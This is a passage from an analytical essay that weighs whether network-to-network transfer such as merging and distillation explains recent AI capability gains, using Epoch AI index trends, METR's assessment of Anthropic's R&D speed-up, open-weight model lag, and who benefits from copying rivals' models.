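Only the last of these clearly resembles transfer, and only when one model writes the data and a different one learns from it. A web browser, for example, can make a model much more useful without another network teaching it anything. People who cite gains of 5 to 20 times as evidence for the forecast are therefore mostly citing gains that don't come from transfer.

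No comparable estimate seems to exist for merging, distillation or moved updates. A general one would be hard to produce because the gain depends so much on what knowledge the source network has that the receiver lacks. Transfer from a network specialized in medicine might improve results on medical questions as much as an enormous amount of extra compute would, yet add nothing on any other test.

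### The trend since 2023

If developers were adding abilities to AI systems faster and faster, overall measures of AI progress might curve upwards. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The website Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

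In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Among earlier and other non-reasoning models, the best score had risen by only 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly 5 points above the line for the other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

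Since then the best score has risen at a steady rate of almost 15 points a year, from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in just under 11 months, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in another 10. Merging and distillation became much more common in published work over this period, but progress did not visibly speed up any further.

That is only weak evidence against a growing contribution from transfer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results to predict later ones. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on three of four measures of progress. But several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so a gradual acceleration could also fit the data.

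### Why the trend can't isolate transfer

According to Epoch AI, within the same few months of 2024 developers let models use more computation for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could explain much of the speed-up without transfer between networks. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain, since an earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

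The pattern across subjects fits these explanations. The measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On it, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not mainly trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

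Post-training and longer answers can together raise a model's score on the index without making the model larger. In July 2025, Alibaba released an instruct version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 139.0, and a thinking version, which scored 144.8. The difference equals about five months of progress at the current rate. It isn't possible to tell from the scores whether Alibaba trained either version on text from other models.

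To measure the contribution of transfer, one would need to know what developers could have achieved with the same resources if they had not used it:

contribution of transfer = actual progress − progress with the same resources but no transfer

Nobody observes the second quantity. Suppose a company trains ten specialists by reinforcement learning and distils them into one model. Without distillation, it would presumably have trained one model on all ten fields and got a somewhat worse result. Transfer accounts only for the difference between the two results, but the index records the whole improvement. The extra 8 points a year since 2024 are not an upper limit on transfer's contribution either, because another source of progress may have slowed at the same time.

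The index can also miss gains that would count as successes under the forecast. Teaching a language model to interpret images of galaxies gives it a new sense but would hardly change its average on general benchmarks. A single score can hide differences between fields, even in the leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering.

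A high index score doesn't guarantee that a model can combine its abilities in real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

### A possible feedback at Anthropic

The even pace may have ended in late 2026. Globaia reports that the best score by November was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range that reaches up to about 174, so the new score is at the upper edge of what one would expect if the pace had not changed.

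The comparison is also inexact, so one high score from a different edition is not enough to establish a new trend. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new results. GPT-4, for example, has 126 points in the September data but 122 in the November version. Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents it as a better way to estimate the uncertainty.

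Stronger evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Globaia reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

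METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. The models mainly assist human researchers and don't yet make the most important contributions on their own.

In the accumulation model, b is greater than zero here because a model's existing abilities help produce the next ones. But they do so through research. Claude writes code and runs experiments, people use the results to train a better model, and the new model still has to learn its abilities in training. This doesn't require networks to share anything directly. The finding therefore supports a fast pace of progress, but not the forecast's explanation for it.

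Transfer may have contributed to the speed-up, for instance if earlier models served as teachers for later ones. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had decided not to share exactly what was driving the speed-up.

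The size of the speed-up is also disputable. METR thought the index might exaggerate it by favouring tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow. Adding other companies' models to the data lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, the lower figure is more accurate, because some of Anthropic's rapid improvement was catching up. But the lower figure could be wrong if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks.

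Employees' estimates in informal polls were much higher: they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

It is also unclear whether each gain in AI speeds up the next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, but that the unreleased ones point to a faster ongoing pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Progress would be compounding only if that pace kept increasing. According to Globaia, if the new pace continues, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate. In a forecasting model where each gain speeds up the next, it would bring four to five.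 METR's data can't yet distinguish between these two scenarios.

### Whether the gains spread between developers

Sharing could speed up the whole field without helping any one developer get ahead, which was part of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A rough indication of how quickly abilities spread is the gap between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

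Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January, or 8 index points. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by field, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows:

| Measure | Date of estimate | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
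| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open models look closer to closed ones when the lag is measured in months rather than points. At 14 points a year, closed models would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. A likely reason for the difference is that scores rise in steps. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first closed model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which beat it by more than a point a little over four months earlier. In July, the best closed model was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3.

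A lag of several months is short compared with the time it takes to develop an AI system from nothing, so something evidently spreads between developers, though not necessarily anything stored in a network. Developers read the same papers, buy similar processors and hire one another's staff. Epoch AI names both distillation and talent as ways Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the leaders, but the lag doesn't show how much each contributes.

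### Copying a rival's model

A company that can use a rival's model can distil it offline, without access to its weights. The results have varied greatly. In 2023, Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on people's conversations with ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's table, Vicuna scored 93.9 and LLaMA-13B scored 99.9. The margins of error overlap, so Vicuna may not have been worse, but there is no sign of a broad gain in ability. A year later, Meta's smaller Llama 3-8B scored 116.3, far more than Vicuna.

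Microsoft used text from GPT-4 models much more extensively for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, including generated text throughout training. Phi-4 scored 131.0 in December 2024, slightly above GPT-4o's 129.4 from the previous month. This suggests that generated text can transfer a great deal of ability if it makes up a substantial part of the training data and developers select it well. This method can make a new model better, but Phi-4 still needed a full training run.

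The leading developers worry about helping rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speed-up risked showing others how to go faster. Both statements concern research methods, not the outputs of a model. They suggest that Anthropic thinks others could use its methods easily enough to make secrecy worthwhile, although it also has commercial reasons to say so.

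Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a similar assumption about theft. According to Globaia, they think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and follow within a few months. Whoever steals a recipe must still pay to train the model, whereas stolen weights can be run immediately.

### Who gains more

Transfer arguably narrows the gap between leaders and followers, because a follower can learn from everyone ahead of it, while the leader has no better model to copy. Copying also lets the follower skip the leader's failed experiments. If a leader spends 100 units of resources finding a method and 20 on the final training run, a follower that obtains the method needs only the 20. Unless the leader can keep its methods and outputs private, each advance reduces the resources followers need to catch up.

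However, the methods that transfer abilities best give the leading company an advantage. Merging requires models that descend from the same starting model, and distillation has worked best between such models. A company can easily meet this condition with its own models. An outsider usually gets only the text a model produces, which rules out merging and makes on-policy distillation much harder.

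Open weights make the exchange even less equal. A closed developer can download an open-weight model and use its weights, internal representations and probabilities, but the open developer can't do the same with the closed model. Even a leading developer could benefit, because a strong model can learn from a weaker one with different knowledge, though there may not be much worth taking.

The leader can also use its unreleased models as teachers, which nobody else can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models were behind the company's recent progress, and the first finished training in July 2026. By the time METR published its findings in November, Anthropic could have been learning from that model for over three months, while rivals could copy only the released ones. Estimates of the open-weight lag that compare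 release dates don't count this delay. Open developers may have unreleased models too, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than those estimates.

Even a constant lag can lead to a growing gap in ability:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

If the leader improves by 14 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by 4.7 points. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's recent pace on its own version of the index, the same follower would trail by 9.7 points. The gap would roughly double even if followers copied just as promptly as before and improved as fast as the leader. Transfer would have to shorten the lag to keep the gap from widening.
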